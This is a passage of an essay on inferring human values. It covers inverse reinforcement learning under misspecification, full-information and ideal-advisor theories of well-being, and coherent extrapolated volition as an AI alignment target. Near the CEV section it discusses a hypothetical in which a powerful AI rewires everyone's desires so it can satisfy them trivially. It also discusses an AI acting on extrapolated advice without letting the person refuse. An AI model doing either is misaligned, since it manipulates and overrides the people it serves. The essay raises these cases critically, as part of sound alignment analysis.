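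The researchers also tested this with ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made the program's assumptions more like the players' actual behavior, its estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved.

Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank every way of behaving identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. They proved that if a program is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, the error can be about 0.5 or more.

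The earlier kitchen bonus shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward function gives someone 90 points for entering the kitchen and takes away 100 points for leaving it one step later. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, the later loss counts as 90 points at the time of entering, so the two amounts cancel out and have no effect on behavior. Amounts of 90,000 and 100,000 would also cancel out. But if the program assumes that each step reduces the value by 9%, these larger amounts leave a net loss of 1,000 points, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about.

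Skalse and Abate also proved that for most standard accounts of behavior, two people with nearly opposite wants can behave almost identically. Someone who slightly prefers tea might choose it 50.1% of the time, and someone who slightly prefers coffee might choose tea 49.9% of the time. A tiny error in the observed rates would make a program mistake one for the other. That mistake would matter little, because neither person would mind the wrong drink much, but Skalse and Abate's measure of how much wants differ ignores the strength of preferences. Some mistakes are harmless even by that measure. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that a program that is wrong only about how random a person's choices are will still rank everything correctly.

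The two teams disagree partly because Skalse and Abate ask what could go wrong for some possible set of wants, while Hong and colleagues ask what happens on average. In the landing game, the only unknown was the pad's position, a single number, so the program could not have wrongly inferred a passion for kitchens. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible wants might avoid some of their results, but then somebody has to make sure that the person's real wants are among those allowed, which is easy for the position of a landing pad but hard for everything a person wants in life. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that nobody will realistically eliminate these problems, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

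### Whether there is a true answer

All of this can be read in two ways. The first is that the woman with the alarm has a true reward function that the program can't see. Skalse and Abate assume this in their mathematics, since they measure how far the learned rewards are from the true ones. The example of the envious person who never hurts anyone supports this reading, because the envy is real whether or not a choice ever shows it. If wants are hidden in this way, new kinds of evidence should help reveal them. Until a program has that evidence, it should allow for several explanations and prefer help that would do little harm whichever of them is true, such as offering the woman a different alarm and letting her decline.

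On the second reading, there is no fact about what she wants beyond the model that somebody chooses. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that philosophers such as Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett emphasized how useful attributing goals to an agent is for predicting and explaining its behavior. If goals are only useful descriptions, then two pairs that predict the same behavior are equally good descriptions, and neither is the true one. A helper would still have to choose between them, and could choose badly.

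Armstrong and Mindermann's wording fits both readings. They write of a "true decomposition", but they call an explanation reasonable if it agrees with human judgments about rationality, and they stress that those judgments vary. Their theorem shows that behavior alone doesn't settle what a person wants. The second reading follows from this only if wanting is nothing more than behavior.

That is hard to believe about the reversed explanations. Someone who touches a hot stove and pulls away is not trying to feel pain and failing, and knows this from how the burn feels. It is more plausible for the first two rows of the table, because at six in the morning the woman may be both tempted and really tired. There may be no fact about how much of her wish to stay in bed is a lapse and how much is what she wants.

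## Why desires might need correcting by full information

A program that allowed perfectly for a person's errors and gave them exactly what they want might still do them no good, although according to the *desire theory* of well-being it would always do them some good. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes the simplest version, on which a person benefits whenever something they want to be the case is the case, even if they don't feel satisfied. The more strongly they want it, the more they benefit. The theory is a form of *subjectivism*, because it holds that people's attitudes make things good for them.

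Ignorance is a problem for the simple version. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Conversely, someone who has never tried pineapple may have no desire for it even though they would love the taste. Full-information accounts handle both cases by appealing to what people would want if they knew more. Philosophers use the term *idealization* for this move from people's actual attitudes to those they would have under better conditions.

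### Five definitions

Philosophers and economists have proposed different conditions:

- Sidgwick (1907), in *Methods of Ethics*, equated the good with the desirable. Something is desirable for a person if they would desire it on thinking they could get it, with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what having it would be like. Sidgwick formulated this view but did not finally accept it.
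- John Rawls wrote in 1971 that a person's good depends on the most rational long-term plan of life for them. They would choose this plan after careful reflection, knowing all the relevant facts, on what it would be like to carry out each plan and which would best serve their more fundamental desires.
- Richard Brandt held in 1979 that a person's good is the satisfaction of desires that would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*. In this process the person takes in all the relevant available information as vividly as possible, while alert and without doubting it, and more than once if necessary.
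- John Harsanyi's definition from 1982, which Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, quotes, refers to the preferences people would have with "all the relevant factual information" and in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice".
- Peter Railton's definition from 1986 refers to what a person would want themselves to want if they considered their present situation while "fully and vividly informed" about themselves and their circumstances. They would also make no errors of reasoning and always take suitable means to their ends.

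All five would correct the desire of a thirsty person who unknowingly reaches for a glass of bleach, but they differ about other mistakes. Sidgwick, Rawls and Railton also correct failures of imagination, as when someone knows that a job involves a two-hour commute but hasn't pictured making it every day in winter. Harsanyi's wording covers choices people make in a panic or a rage. He would also exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy, but as a moral restriction, since a sadist may be fully informed.

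Brandt was especially interested in desires that people acquire through faulty learning. For example, someone who was bitten by one dog in childhood may have disliked all dogs ever since. Repeatedly and vividly going over the facts about other dogs is supposed to wear the dislike away. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that this procedure separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, which is not the same as separating rational desires from irrational ones.

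Brandt used "available" information to mean what the science of the person's own time could provide. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), a set of lecture notes, questions this limit. In 1900 nobody had established that smoking causes lung cancer, so a smoker's desire to smoke might have survived Brandt's test even though smoking was as dangerous then as it is now. The other four definitions have no such limit.

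### From wanting to advising

Once a theory requires desires to be informed, its requirements tend to grow. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, starts with someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. Facts about the drug would be enough to correct that desire. But to choose between two films, a person also needs to know about the alternatives, understand the information, and know how each film would affect them, which they can find out only by watching both. Extending these requirements to a whole life produces an informed self who has experienced every life open to the person and differs from them in many ways.

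A fully informed version of a person may not want for itself what the actual person needs. Suppose someone wants to see a film tonight but doesn't know when it starts. Looking up the time would be good for them, but their informed self already knows it and has no desire to look it up. An account based on what the informed self wants for itself would therefore wrongly imply that looking up the time does the person no good.

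The informed self can also want things that are useless to the actual person. Heathwood quotes James Griffin, who points out that giving him caviar now would be no favor, even if he would love it after training his palate. Shemmer's example is a laborer whose informed self has learned mathematics and longs to work on a difficult problem.

Railton's definition avoids both difficulties because it is based on what the informed self would want the actual person to want. Philosophers call an informed self in this role an *ideal advisor*. The advisor would want the filmgoer to look up the times and might want Griffin to skip the caviar. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) discusses Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. An informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help and milk would not, so he would want the actual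 Lonnie to want clear liquids.

The definition doesn't specify what the advisor should aim at. Shemmer imagines an advisor who loves expensive wine but recommends a cheap one, because the actual person wouldn't enjoy the expensive wine enough to justify its price. This advice is sensible, but it already relies on a view about what is good for the person. Heathwood adds that an advisor might despise the person's ignorance and wish them ill. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the definition circular, since a benevolent advisor is one who wants what is good for the person.

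### Two intuitions

The MIT notes use two principles to present an argument by the philosopher Don Loeb. The first is that what is good for a person depends substantially on what that person desires. Railton defends a similar principle, that a person's good must be something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. It is hard to see how we could benefit someone by giving them things that would never interest them.

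The second principle is that how much a person's desire counts in favor of something also depends on how well informed the person is. Railton (2003) writes in *Facts, Values, and Norms* that people's wants often "reflect ignorance, confusion, or lack of consideration". If I would regret seeking something once I knew more about it, my wanting it now is a weak reason to pursue it.

Together, these principles suggest an argument for full-information accounts:

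1. Nothing is good for a person unless it could move that person.
2. Motives that a person forms with more information are a better guide to their good than motives they form with less.
3. So a person's good is whatever would move them if they had full information.

Loeb thinks no account fully satisfies both principles. Brandt's account stays close to the actual person but leaves out facts that matter to their good. Railton's includes those facts but relies on what a greatly improved version of the person would want, and one can dispute whether that version has authority over the actual person.

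The second premise is also ambiguous. Information clearly improves people's choices, but it could do so just by showing them better ways to get what they already want. The argument needs the stronger claim that information also improves what people want for its own sake.

### Mistakes about means

Murphy (1999) argues in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that false beliefs give us no reason to abandon actual desires. Heathwood reports that Murphy denies that instrumental desires exist. On this view, a thirsty person who unknowingly drinks a glass of bleach wants relief from thirst and believes that the glass will provide it, but has no further desire to drink what is in it. Drinking the bleach leaves the desire for relief unsatisfied, so the simple theory already implies that the bleach is no good to them.

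*Theorizing about desire (2008)* supports this with the example of someone who tries to eat a plastic apple. We could say that they want to eat the plastic apple, or that they want a pleasant taste and mistakenly believe the apple will provide it. The second description also explains why they stop after the first bite.

*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives an example that seems to require idealization. Ahmed wants to catch the 7:00 train and thinks he has to leave home at 6:00. Leaving at 6:30 would be early enough, and he would rather spend the extra half hour at home. He actually prefers to leave at 6:00, but that isn't better for him. Murphy's approach gives the right answer without asking what Ahmed would prefer if he were informed. Ahmed wants to catch the train and to stay at home longer, and leaving at 6:30 satisfies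 both desires.

A less radical option is to accept that instrumental desires exist but not count their satisfaction as a benefit. Heathwood's example is someone who wants snow in the mountains only for a ski trip, which she then has to cancel. When the snow arrives, it does her no good. One problem with this restriction is that a father who wants his son to get straight A's seems to benefit when he sees the report card, even if he wants the grades only as a means to something else.

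Heathwood also considers an intrinsic desire that seems to need correcting. Someone longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. They want the pie for its own sake, so ignoring instrumental desires doesn't help. But eating it would frustrate many of their other desires, such as their desires to avoid feeling sick and to go on a hike. If they want the pie with a strength of 3 and want to avoid the consequences with a strength of 10, eating it leaves them 7 worse off. The simple theory can explain why they shouldn't eat the pie while still counting the pleasure of getting it as a small benefit. The explanation would work even if they still craved the pie after learning about the allergy.

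### Desires that information might change

The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart is a harder case if she wants this marriage for its own sake but is wrong about what it would be like. According to Sobel, the philosopher Donald Hubin would take her later disappointment as a sign that she never desired the marriage intrinsically. On this reading, she wanted a happy marriage and was wrong about how to get one.

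That may well be true of her, but an observer could explain away almost any mistaken desire in the same way, by describing the disappointment as a failure to get something more general, such as enjoyment. The person may not have been seeking that. Someone who wants to climb a mountain may have a miserable time and still be glad to have climbed it. A helper needs evidence that the person had the more general end before treating a mistake as one about means.

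Missing desires raise a similar problem. A person who has never tried pineapple probably already wants pleasant tastes, so telling them about pineapple only shows them a new way to get one. Zhuang mentions people who became devoted to music after hearing it for the first time. They may have had no earlier desire that music satisfied. A simple desire theory could count the desires they acquired afterward, as it counts the later frustrations in the pie case. But it would then also seem to favor a drug that created a craving and kept satisfying it.

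Other desires have a strange history but involve no current mistake. Hubin imagines someone who has so often enjoyed a cool drink after turning on a tap that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. She knows what taps do and may know how she came to have the desire. Brandt's therapy might remove it, but it isn't obvious that this would correct anything. Murphy sees no reason to discount a desire merely because a false belief caused it. That seems right about someone who took up gardening because he expected it to impress a neighbor, and who now loves gardening even though the neighbor never noticed.

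Information also won't remove every desire that seems pointless. Rawls imagined a talented person whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. Heathwood doubts that full and vivid information must always extinguish such a desire. Anyone who assumes it would may already be judging that counting grass is a waste of a life.

This leaves fairly few cases that support the second premise. In these, a person wants something for its own sake, has a false idea of what it is like, and would stop wanting it if they learned the truth. Also, none of their other desires explains why it would be bad for them. The marriage may be one of these cases, and so may the revenge that someone gives up after learning what revenge does to civilizations.

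### Enoch's watch

Even in these cases, it isn't obvious why the informed desire should count for more than the actual one. David Enoch makes this point in *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel quotes at length. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge your watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to charge the battery.

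Subjectivists think that desires make things good for people. Enoch argues that they therefore have no reason to improve those desires, just as someone whose watch determined the time would have no reason to adjust it. If they say that informed desires are more accurate, they admit that there is something independent of desires to be accurate about. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism*, Enoch accepts that someone could believe that motives merely track independent truths about reasons, but notes that philosophers who idealize desires don't usually mean this.

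Subjectivists could reply that idealization gives more plausible answers. Enoch thinks this reply is ad hoc, because many theories could produce the same answers. Subjectivists could also point out that people already try to learn more when they are unsure what would be good for them. Enoch explains this by saying that people ordinarily assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent truth to discover. He concedes that his argument doesn't defeat subjectivists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value.

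Sobel replies that there is an independent truth to track, but it is about what the options are like rather than about what is good. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers vary the order of the flavors and have the person cleanse their palate between them. They do this so that the person tastes each flavor as it really is, and they don't need to know beforehand which one should win. Similarly, the woman desires the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Accurate information ensures that she responds to the actual marriage, and her response can still determine whether it is good for her.

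Sobel adds that full information would have been a bad choice for philosophers trying to get the answers they wanted, because it is very hard to know what a fully informed person would want. Enoch also thinks that only actual desires connect people closely enough to their own good. Sobel replies that people don't usually feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. For example, visitors to a town ask locals where to eat, and they aren't troubled that the answers may change which restaurant they want.

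Sobel's reply succeeds for the marriage, but it justifies less than some of the five definitions require. It supports requiring an accurate picture of each option, but gives no reason to change the desires of someone who already has one, such as the woman who likes turning on taps. It therefore supports Sidgwick's forecast better than Brandt's therapy. Sobel also accepts that the rationale weakens if no informed self could have such a forecast of every option. Other critics, and Sobel's own earlier work, give reasons to doubt that any informed self could.

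Enoch's challenge also applies to theories that count only actual intrinsic desires. He asks Hubin why only some actual desires should count. Murphy can answer this if instrumental desires don't exist, because then the theory leaves out no actual desires.

People who treat preferences as evidence avoid the challenge. Fumagalli cites Hausman and McPherson's view that people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them if they are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do so. On that view, informing people makes their preferences more reliable evidence, just as charging the watch makes it more reliable. But then something other than preferences makes things good for people, and anyone who wants to check the evidence has to know what that something is.

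### Informed rather than ideal

Fumagalli defends a more modest kind of idealization, which uses *informed* preferences. These are the preferences people can form using considered judgment and accurate information about their options. *Ideal* preferences, as in Harsanyi's account, are those people would have with complete information and unlimited ability to reason. Fumagalli calls the ideal version untenable but thinks the informed version withstands the main objections, including that nobody can reconstruct such preferences and that the theory depends on dubious normative commitments.

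Information comes in degrees, and Fumagalli argues that the amount a person needs can reasonably vary with the person and the choice. Someone choosing a phone plan needs to know about prices and coverage, but doesn't need to have experienced every possible life. This standard is much closer than full information to something a developer could provide. But the same person can have different informed preferences depending on how much information is required, and somebody has to decide how much that is.

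Fumagalli also requires preferences to be reasonably consistent, which information alone may not achieve. Greaves and Lederman mention someone who prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream. At least one of these preferences has to change to break the cycle, but the person may already know everything about all three desserts. Fumagalli quotes economists who call the idea of complete information "inescapably normative", and they have a stronger case when the correction goes beyond facts in this way.

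### What a program would have to learn

Greaves and Lederman note that some theorists require informed preferences to keep the person's fundamental values, while others let information change those values. Finding the first kind of informed preference is a much smaller task for a program. To help Ahmed, it needs information on how much he values catching the train and staying at home, and on how long the journey takes. It can then calculate that he should leave at 6:30, and check its answer by telling him the journey time.

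Belief correction relies on the assumption that a person's ends stay the same. In the bleach example, the program could work out how much the person valued water and bleach from two choices only because those values were the same both times. If learning about the glass also changed how much the person valued what was in it, the second choice would involve two new unknowns, and two choices can't determine four values. The program would need separate evidence of how the person's wants respond to information, from watching them learn or from people like them. It would also need a way to tell whether a change in those wants was an improvement.

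A program that corrects only beliefs about means could still help the woman who wants to marry her sweetheart. If it knows that he wants to live abroad and she wants to stay near her family, it can tell her about the conflict without predicting whether she will still want to marry him or deciding that she shouldn't.

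## Whether a fully informed self can judge for us

Telling the woman about her sweetheart's plans leaves the decision to her. On a full-information account, the best choice is the one that a fully informed version of her would want or recommend. This works only if such a person is possible and her opinion is worth following. Philosophers raised doubts about both in the late 1980s and the 1990s. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that the approach is unworkable, but in 2009 still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible.

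Most of the objections are easier to follow with an example of a choice between two very different lives. Suppose a 25-year-old violinist can have a child or spend her life touring, but not both.

### Informed selves who disagree

The violinist's advice to herself might depend on how old she is when she learns all the facts. At 25 she loves applause and hates routine, and she might recommend touring. At 45 she might know the same facts but recommend the child, because she cares about other things. Sobel argues that people's values change over their lives and that full information wouldn't remove the differences. A person therefore has many informed selves, and some of them will give conflicting advice.

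Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, who posts as crazy88, find problems with the obvious solutions. Choosing the informed self of one particular age seems arbitrary. Combining the advice of several informed selves requires a common scale for how much each one cares, which is as hard to find as a scale for comparing different people. The informed selves also seem unlikely to all agree, so anyone who claims they would needs an argument.

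A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggests accepting that informed selves disagree. Nobody expects a definition of "bald" to classify every head, and a definition of a person's good may not have to rank every pair of lives. It could rank two lives when the informed selves agree and call them incomparable when they don't. Many comparisons would remain, such as another commenter's example that a day with a good book is better than a day of beatings from angry baboons. But this solution doesn't settle the choice about the child, and people most want help with choices of that kind. A single eccentric informed self would also be enough to make two lives incomparable, by disagreeing with the rest.

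The informed selves might agree more if they reported how good each life felt instead of which life they wanted. *Against utilitarianism* describes a proposal in which a judge compares lives two at a time and a points system handles close calls. Suppose a win earns two points and a tie earns one. If life A clearly beats life C but life B ties with both, A gets three points, B gets two and C gets one. Judges who had felt the same lives should produce roughly the same ranking. But then a life is good because of how it feels, and the judge's desires no longer matter. The violinist's informed self might want her to have the less pleasant life because of what she could achieve in it.

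### Lives that have to be lived

To compare the two lives, the informed violinist has to know what each would be like. She could try to find out in three ways:

1. She could read detailed descriptions. Sobel thinks this isn't enough, because people can judge some lives only by experiencing them.
2. She could live one life after another and remember them all. But the earlier lives would then change the later ones. Sobel gives the example of comparing all of one's possible first kisses. Someone who has had many kisses can't experience the next one as a person would who had never kissed anyone.
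3. She could live one life after another, forget each before the next begins, and get all the memories back at the end.

Sobel considers the third way the most plausible but gives two reasons why it fails. First, remembering a life is different from living it. A small local concert might have meant a great deal to the woman who gave it, but seem trivial once she also remembers being a general and a film star, so she might judge each life badly. Second, getting back so many memories at once might drive her insane. A philosopher could stipulate that she stays sane, but Muehlhauser and Williamson note that anyone who stayed sane might be too different from the violinist to speak for her.

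*Against utilitarianism* replies that these are limitations of human minds, which an ideal judge needn't share. This answers the objection about insanity. But the judge was supposed to be a version of the violinist, and the less the judge resembles the violinist, the less reason we have to treat the judge's wishes as a guide to the violinist's good.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the idea of a fully informed self who can judge for us is incoherent. Norlin (1995) explains her argument by contrasting a choice between lives with a choice between ice creams. Choosing licorice over peach doesn't change your tastes, but choosing whether to spend your life caring closely about other people or stubbornly ignoring their feelings also means deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. A person already has to be a certain way to appreciate either life fully. A judge who could appreciate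 both would have to change so completely between them that no settled personality would be left to prefer one. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such a judge is hard to imagine, while Shemmer thinks the argument succeeds against full-information accounts as philosophers usually state them.

The philosopher L. A. Paul found the same obstacle in ordinary decisions. *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences that teach people something they couldn't learn any other way and also change what they care about. Paul imagines an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted love their new lives, but say that no human could understand what it is like. Having a first child may be similar. People often decide by imagining each outcome and picking the one they would like best. The violinist can't do this properly, because she can't accurately imagine being a parent and because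 becoming one would change what she likes.

She could ask parents instead. If most parents with her temperament are glad they had children, that is useful evidence, and a program could collect far more of it than she could. But parents judge with preferences they acquired by becoming parents, and musicians who toured may be just as glad, by standards they acquired on tour. She could use the evidence to predict how she would feel after either choice, but not to determine which of those feelings should count now.

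Paul suggests that people can decide by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. This is sensible advice for the violinist, but it doesn't help us define her good as what an ideal advisor would want, because the advisor has nothing left to discover.

These arguments are convincing for some lives, but they don't show that experience is always necessary. Nobody has to spend a day with the baboons to know that the book is better. Someone who likes most fruit can learn a lot about pineapple from a friend with similar tastes.

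### Whether the advisor would think us better off dead

Sobel's last objection is that the informed self might decide that the actual person would be better off dead. People sometimes think this about a future with severe brain damage, because it seems unbearable compared with their present life, although they might be content living it. An informed self that had experienced much richer lives, with much greater abilities, might see the violinist's ordinary life the same way.

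Muehlhauser and Williamson add that recommending death isn't always wrong. Sobel worries that the advisor might recommend it only because of the contrast with her own life, even if the violinist's life is good by any ordinary standard.

One could tell the advisor to ignore the contrast and ask whether the life is worth having in itself. But whoever gives that instruction needs a standard for what makes a life worth having, which the account was supposed to supply. *Against utilitarianism* dismisses the objection on the grounds that the objection attributes human reactions to the advisor. That would be a good reply if the advisor only made calculations, but on a full-information account, the advisor's reactions are what make things good for the person. A defender therefore needs a further reason to keep the convenient reactions and discard the rest.

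### Why the advisor's wishes should matter to the person

Suppose there is an ideal advisor, and she recommends the child. The violinist could still ask why she should care. Rosati gives an argument that she might reasonably not care:

1. Something is good for a person only if she could care about it, or at least about the fact that her informed self wants it for her. This has to be true of her as she is on a good day, when she is calm and has the information available to her.
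2. Full information changes what a person cares about, because she may need new emotional capacities to take it in.
3. So she may not care what her informed self wants for her, and in that case it isn't her good.

Norlin describes a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her fully informed advisor needs empathy that she lacks to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them. The advisor may want her to be gentler, but that may not move her any more than it would move someone who hates chocolate to learn that a chocolate-obsessed version of herself would order the chocolate pie.

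Rosati isn't certain how much this proves. According to Shemmer, Rosati allows that the advisor need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as the advisor's point of view addresses the concerns that led the person to want a wider view. But becoming fully informed could give the advisor traits the actual person would find repugnant.

Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers a related argument. Rosati says that full-information accounts can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with her present motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu proposes counting the ideals among the motives. If the blunt friend sometimes wishes she were kinder, her advisor's wishes connect with something she already cares about. The reply doesn't work for someone who is happy being blunt.

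Shemmer describes an informed self who converts to a religion, though the facts only permit the conversion and don't require it. The convert wants the actual person to convert too, but the actual person has no good reason to do so and wouldn't gain one by hearing what the convert wants. Shemmer therefore proposes that advice should count only if the advisor could in principle justify it to the person, or to someone the person has good reason to trust. A patient can accept a treatment on these terms without understanding the chemistry. Shemmer also argues that an account limited in this way no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

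The requirement is still a good one for a helper. It allows advice that rests on facts the person lacks and excludes advice that rests only on the advisor having become someone else. The two would often be hard to tell apart, because learning the facts may have changed the advisor.

### The same facts presented in different ways

In a 1988 paper on Brandt's definition of "good", J. David Velleman argues that full information doesn't determine a single set of desires. A fact affects what people want only through some representation of it, such as a sentence, a picture or a story, and different representations of the same fact can have different effects. For example, the violinist could learn about a baby's first year from a photo album or from an hourly record of its parents' sleep. Both could be accurate, and each could be as vivid as its form allows. She might want a child after seeing the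 album but not after reading the record.

A defender could show her both, but the order might matter, and so might the number of photographs for each bad night. Complete information can be presented in many ways. Nobody can know everything, so the violinist's mind would also have to change a great deal to hold it all. It could change in many different ways, and these could leave her wanting different things.

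Vividly picturing facts can also change a person's desires without seeming to improve them. Allan Gibbard's 1990 book *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* gives the example of Egbert, who enjoys dining with other people. If he vividly pictured what was happening in their digestive systems, he would be too disgusted to eat with them. Everything he pictured would be true, yet it seems wrong to conclude that dining alone is better for him. He isn't making a mistake by thinking about the conversation instead of their digestion.

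Railton's version of the account handles the case of Egbert fairly well. The informed Egbert doesn't want to dine with anybody, but he is supposed to say what he wants for the actual Egbert, who won't be thinking about digestion and will have a pleasant evening. So he can recommend the dinner, but only if he can set his own disgust aside, which people often find difficult. For example, a parent who can't stand heights may be a poor judge of whether a child should take up climbing.

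A defender could also leave out irrelevant facts. Digestion seems irrelevant to whether Egbert should go to dinner, though it matters a great deal if he has an allergy. A rule for relevance would have to separate facts that improve a desire from facts that merely disturb it, and that distinction is part of what the account was supposed to explain.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that an extremely capable AI compute and act on *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV. Muehlhauser and Williamson quote the definition, which begins with "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished to be. The definition also covers how people would want others to carry out the extrapolation, so CEV depends partly on people's meta-preferences.

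Arbital's reference page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes three main changes that an AI would make to its model of each person. The modeled person would know more true facts, consider more arguments and judge their validity, and have more self-knowledge and perhaps more self-control. The page notes that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. The AI would then predict what people would want with these changes and act on the wishes that most of them shared. For example, if nearly everyone still wanted to stay alive but people disagreed about pizza toppings, the AI would protect their lives and take no action on toppings.

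The aim is to let people build such an AI before they know what they are wrong about. In Arbital's example, the ancient Greeks might have told an AI to maximize glorious deaths in battle. They could have avoided this mistake without knowing modern ethics by telling the AI to work out what they would want after learning and thinking more.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, explain why satisfying people's desires would be a dangerous goal for a powerful enough AI. People's preferences are inconsistent and conflict with one another, so it might be easier for the AI to rewire everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground, and then satisfy that desire completely. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend theories based on idealized preferences as a more promising starting point. Those theories avoid the problem if people who understood the rewiring would reject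 it, as they presumably would.

Arbital advises against using CEV for a first attempt at a very capable AI. One reason is that even phrases such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and dependent on values, as a programmer would find when deciding whether to show the violinist the photo album or the sleep record.

### A method instead of a definition

CEV covers all of humanity. Muehlhauser and Williamson call the part that concerns one person Personal CEV, and ask whether the objections to ideal advisors apply to it. They distinguish an *idealized* self, who has certain features such as unlimited knowledge, from an *extrapolated* self, whom the person would become after particular changes or experiences. An extrapolated self doesn't have to be perfect. For example, the violinist after five years of conversations with parents and musicians would be an extrapolated self.

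They also argue that Personal CEV has a different purpose from an ideal advisor theory. The theory defines what it means for something to be good for a person, so it has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV is a method for finding out what is good for a person, so it only has to be accurate enough. Similarly, a thermometer that is off by a tenth of a degree can still show whether a child has a fever, even though its reading would be a poor definition of temperature.

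*Against utilitarianism* similarly asks whether any judge could meet Sobel's standard. Suppose a bomb will go off if a certain computer program ever finishes running. No general method can determine, for every program, whether it will finish, so utilitarians might make the wrong decision about the bomb, as might followers of many other moral theories. If we also allow a judge of lives to make mistakes, the judge can work with incomplete information and sometimes contradict itself.

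The defense is good, but a method can be mistaken only if something else makes its answers right or wrong, as Enoch's watch can be wrong only because the time doesn't depend on it. Muehlhauser and Williamson don't say what makes answers about a person's good right or wrong. Yudkowsky can't rely on the distinction completely, because Arbital also describes a theory of ethics on which "right", as a particular person uses it, refers to what that person's extrapolated volition would want. On that theory, an AI could approximate the extrapolation poorly, but the extrapolation itself couldn't be wrong. Velleman's objection then applies again, since there would have to be one correct extrapolation to approximate.

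### A parliament of selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson illustrate the method with a model inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI simulates many versions of a person, starting from different ages and developing along different paths. It appoints some of them to a parliament, where they vote on what would be best for the person and trade votes with one another. For example, versions who became violinists and care most about having a child might let the others decide where the person lives, in return for their votes on having a child.

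A parliament of informed selves gives an answer when its members disagree. It also avoids the problems with amnesia, because each member lives only one life and nobody has to remember them all. Muehlhauser and Williamson say they would consider themselves better informed about their values if they knew how their own parliaments had voted. That seems reasonable, since a letter from oneself at 60 would be useful in a similar way.

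The model handles Sobel's other concerns less well. No member has lived every life, so members may misjudge the lives they haven't lived. The touring violinists could vote against the child without knowing what they were rejecting. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept this as a source of error, but one that a method might tolerate. They concede that the parliament may not solve the problem of advisors looking down on ordinary lives, since several members could share that contempt.

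Somebody also has to choose the members. If most of the paths the AI simulates would drive the person insane, choosing them at random would produce what Muehlhauser and Williamson call "a vote by the mad". And if the simulations have to be very accurate, they might be beings who can be harmed, so running thousands of them could be wrong.

A parliament's bargaining rules can matter as much as its membership. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection by Thomas Cederborg to Bostrom's original parliament, which represented different moral theories. If the members can't agree, the original rules choose one member at random to decide everything. Cederborg's objection concerns groups of people, but it would also apply to a parliament of one person's selves. Suppose 99 of the violinist's selves would give her a life worth +1, and one embittered self would give her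 one worth −100. Without a deal, the expected value of her life is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. The 99 would do better to accept a life worth 0 than to risk the draw, so the embittered self could demand nearly everything in return for not ruining her.

A simple majority vote would prevent this, but it would ignore how strongly each member cares. The choice of rule affects the result, and the selves can't choose the first rule by vote without already having a voting rule. The parliament therefore replaces Sobel's question of which self to trust with the question of how to set up a fair procedure. That may be easier to answer, but it still requires a normative judgment.

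### How far to idealize

Any definition that requires a judge with a perfect forecast of every life fails, because the problems with experiencing every life mean there is probably no such judge. A definition that requires only full and vivid information fails by Velleman's objection, since different presentations of the information would lead to different answers. Disagreement between informed selves is a less serious problem, provided that the definition can leave some lives unranked.

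A method can tolerate gaps in experience and some disagreement. A bias that all the advisors share is a bigger problem, because adding advisors won't cancel it out. Contempt for ordinary lives could be such a bias, and so could a reaction like Egbert's disgust. If an AI acted on the advisors' recommendation without letting the violinist refuse, either bias alone could make the method unacceptable.

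Developers could treat an absurd recommendation as a sign that the extrapolation had gone wrong and try another version. But Arbital warns against trying a dozen versions of CEV until one passes, because that version would probably still have hidden flaws. A simpler kind of help sometimes avoids this problem. Arbital gives the example of a person with circular preferences among pizza toppings. A helper could explain the circularity and ask what the person would like done about it. If the answer depended on how the helper explained it, the helper could let the person choose a topping and just make sure the pizza wasn't poisonous.

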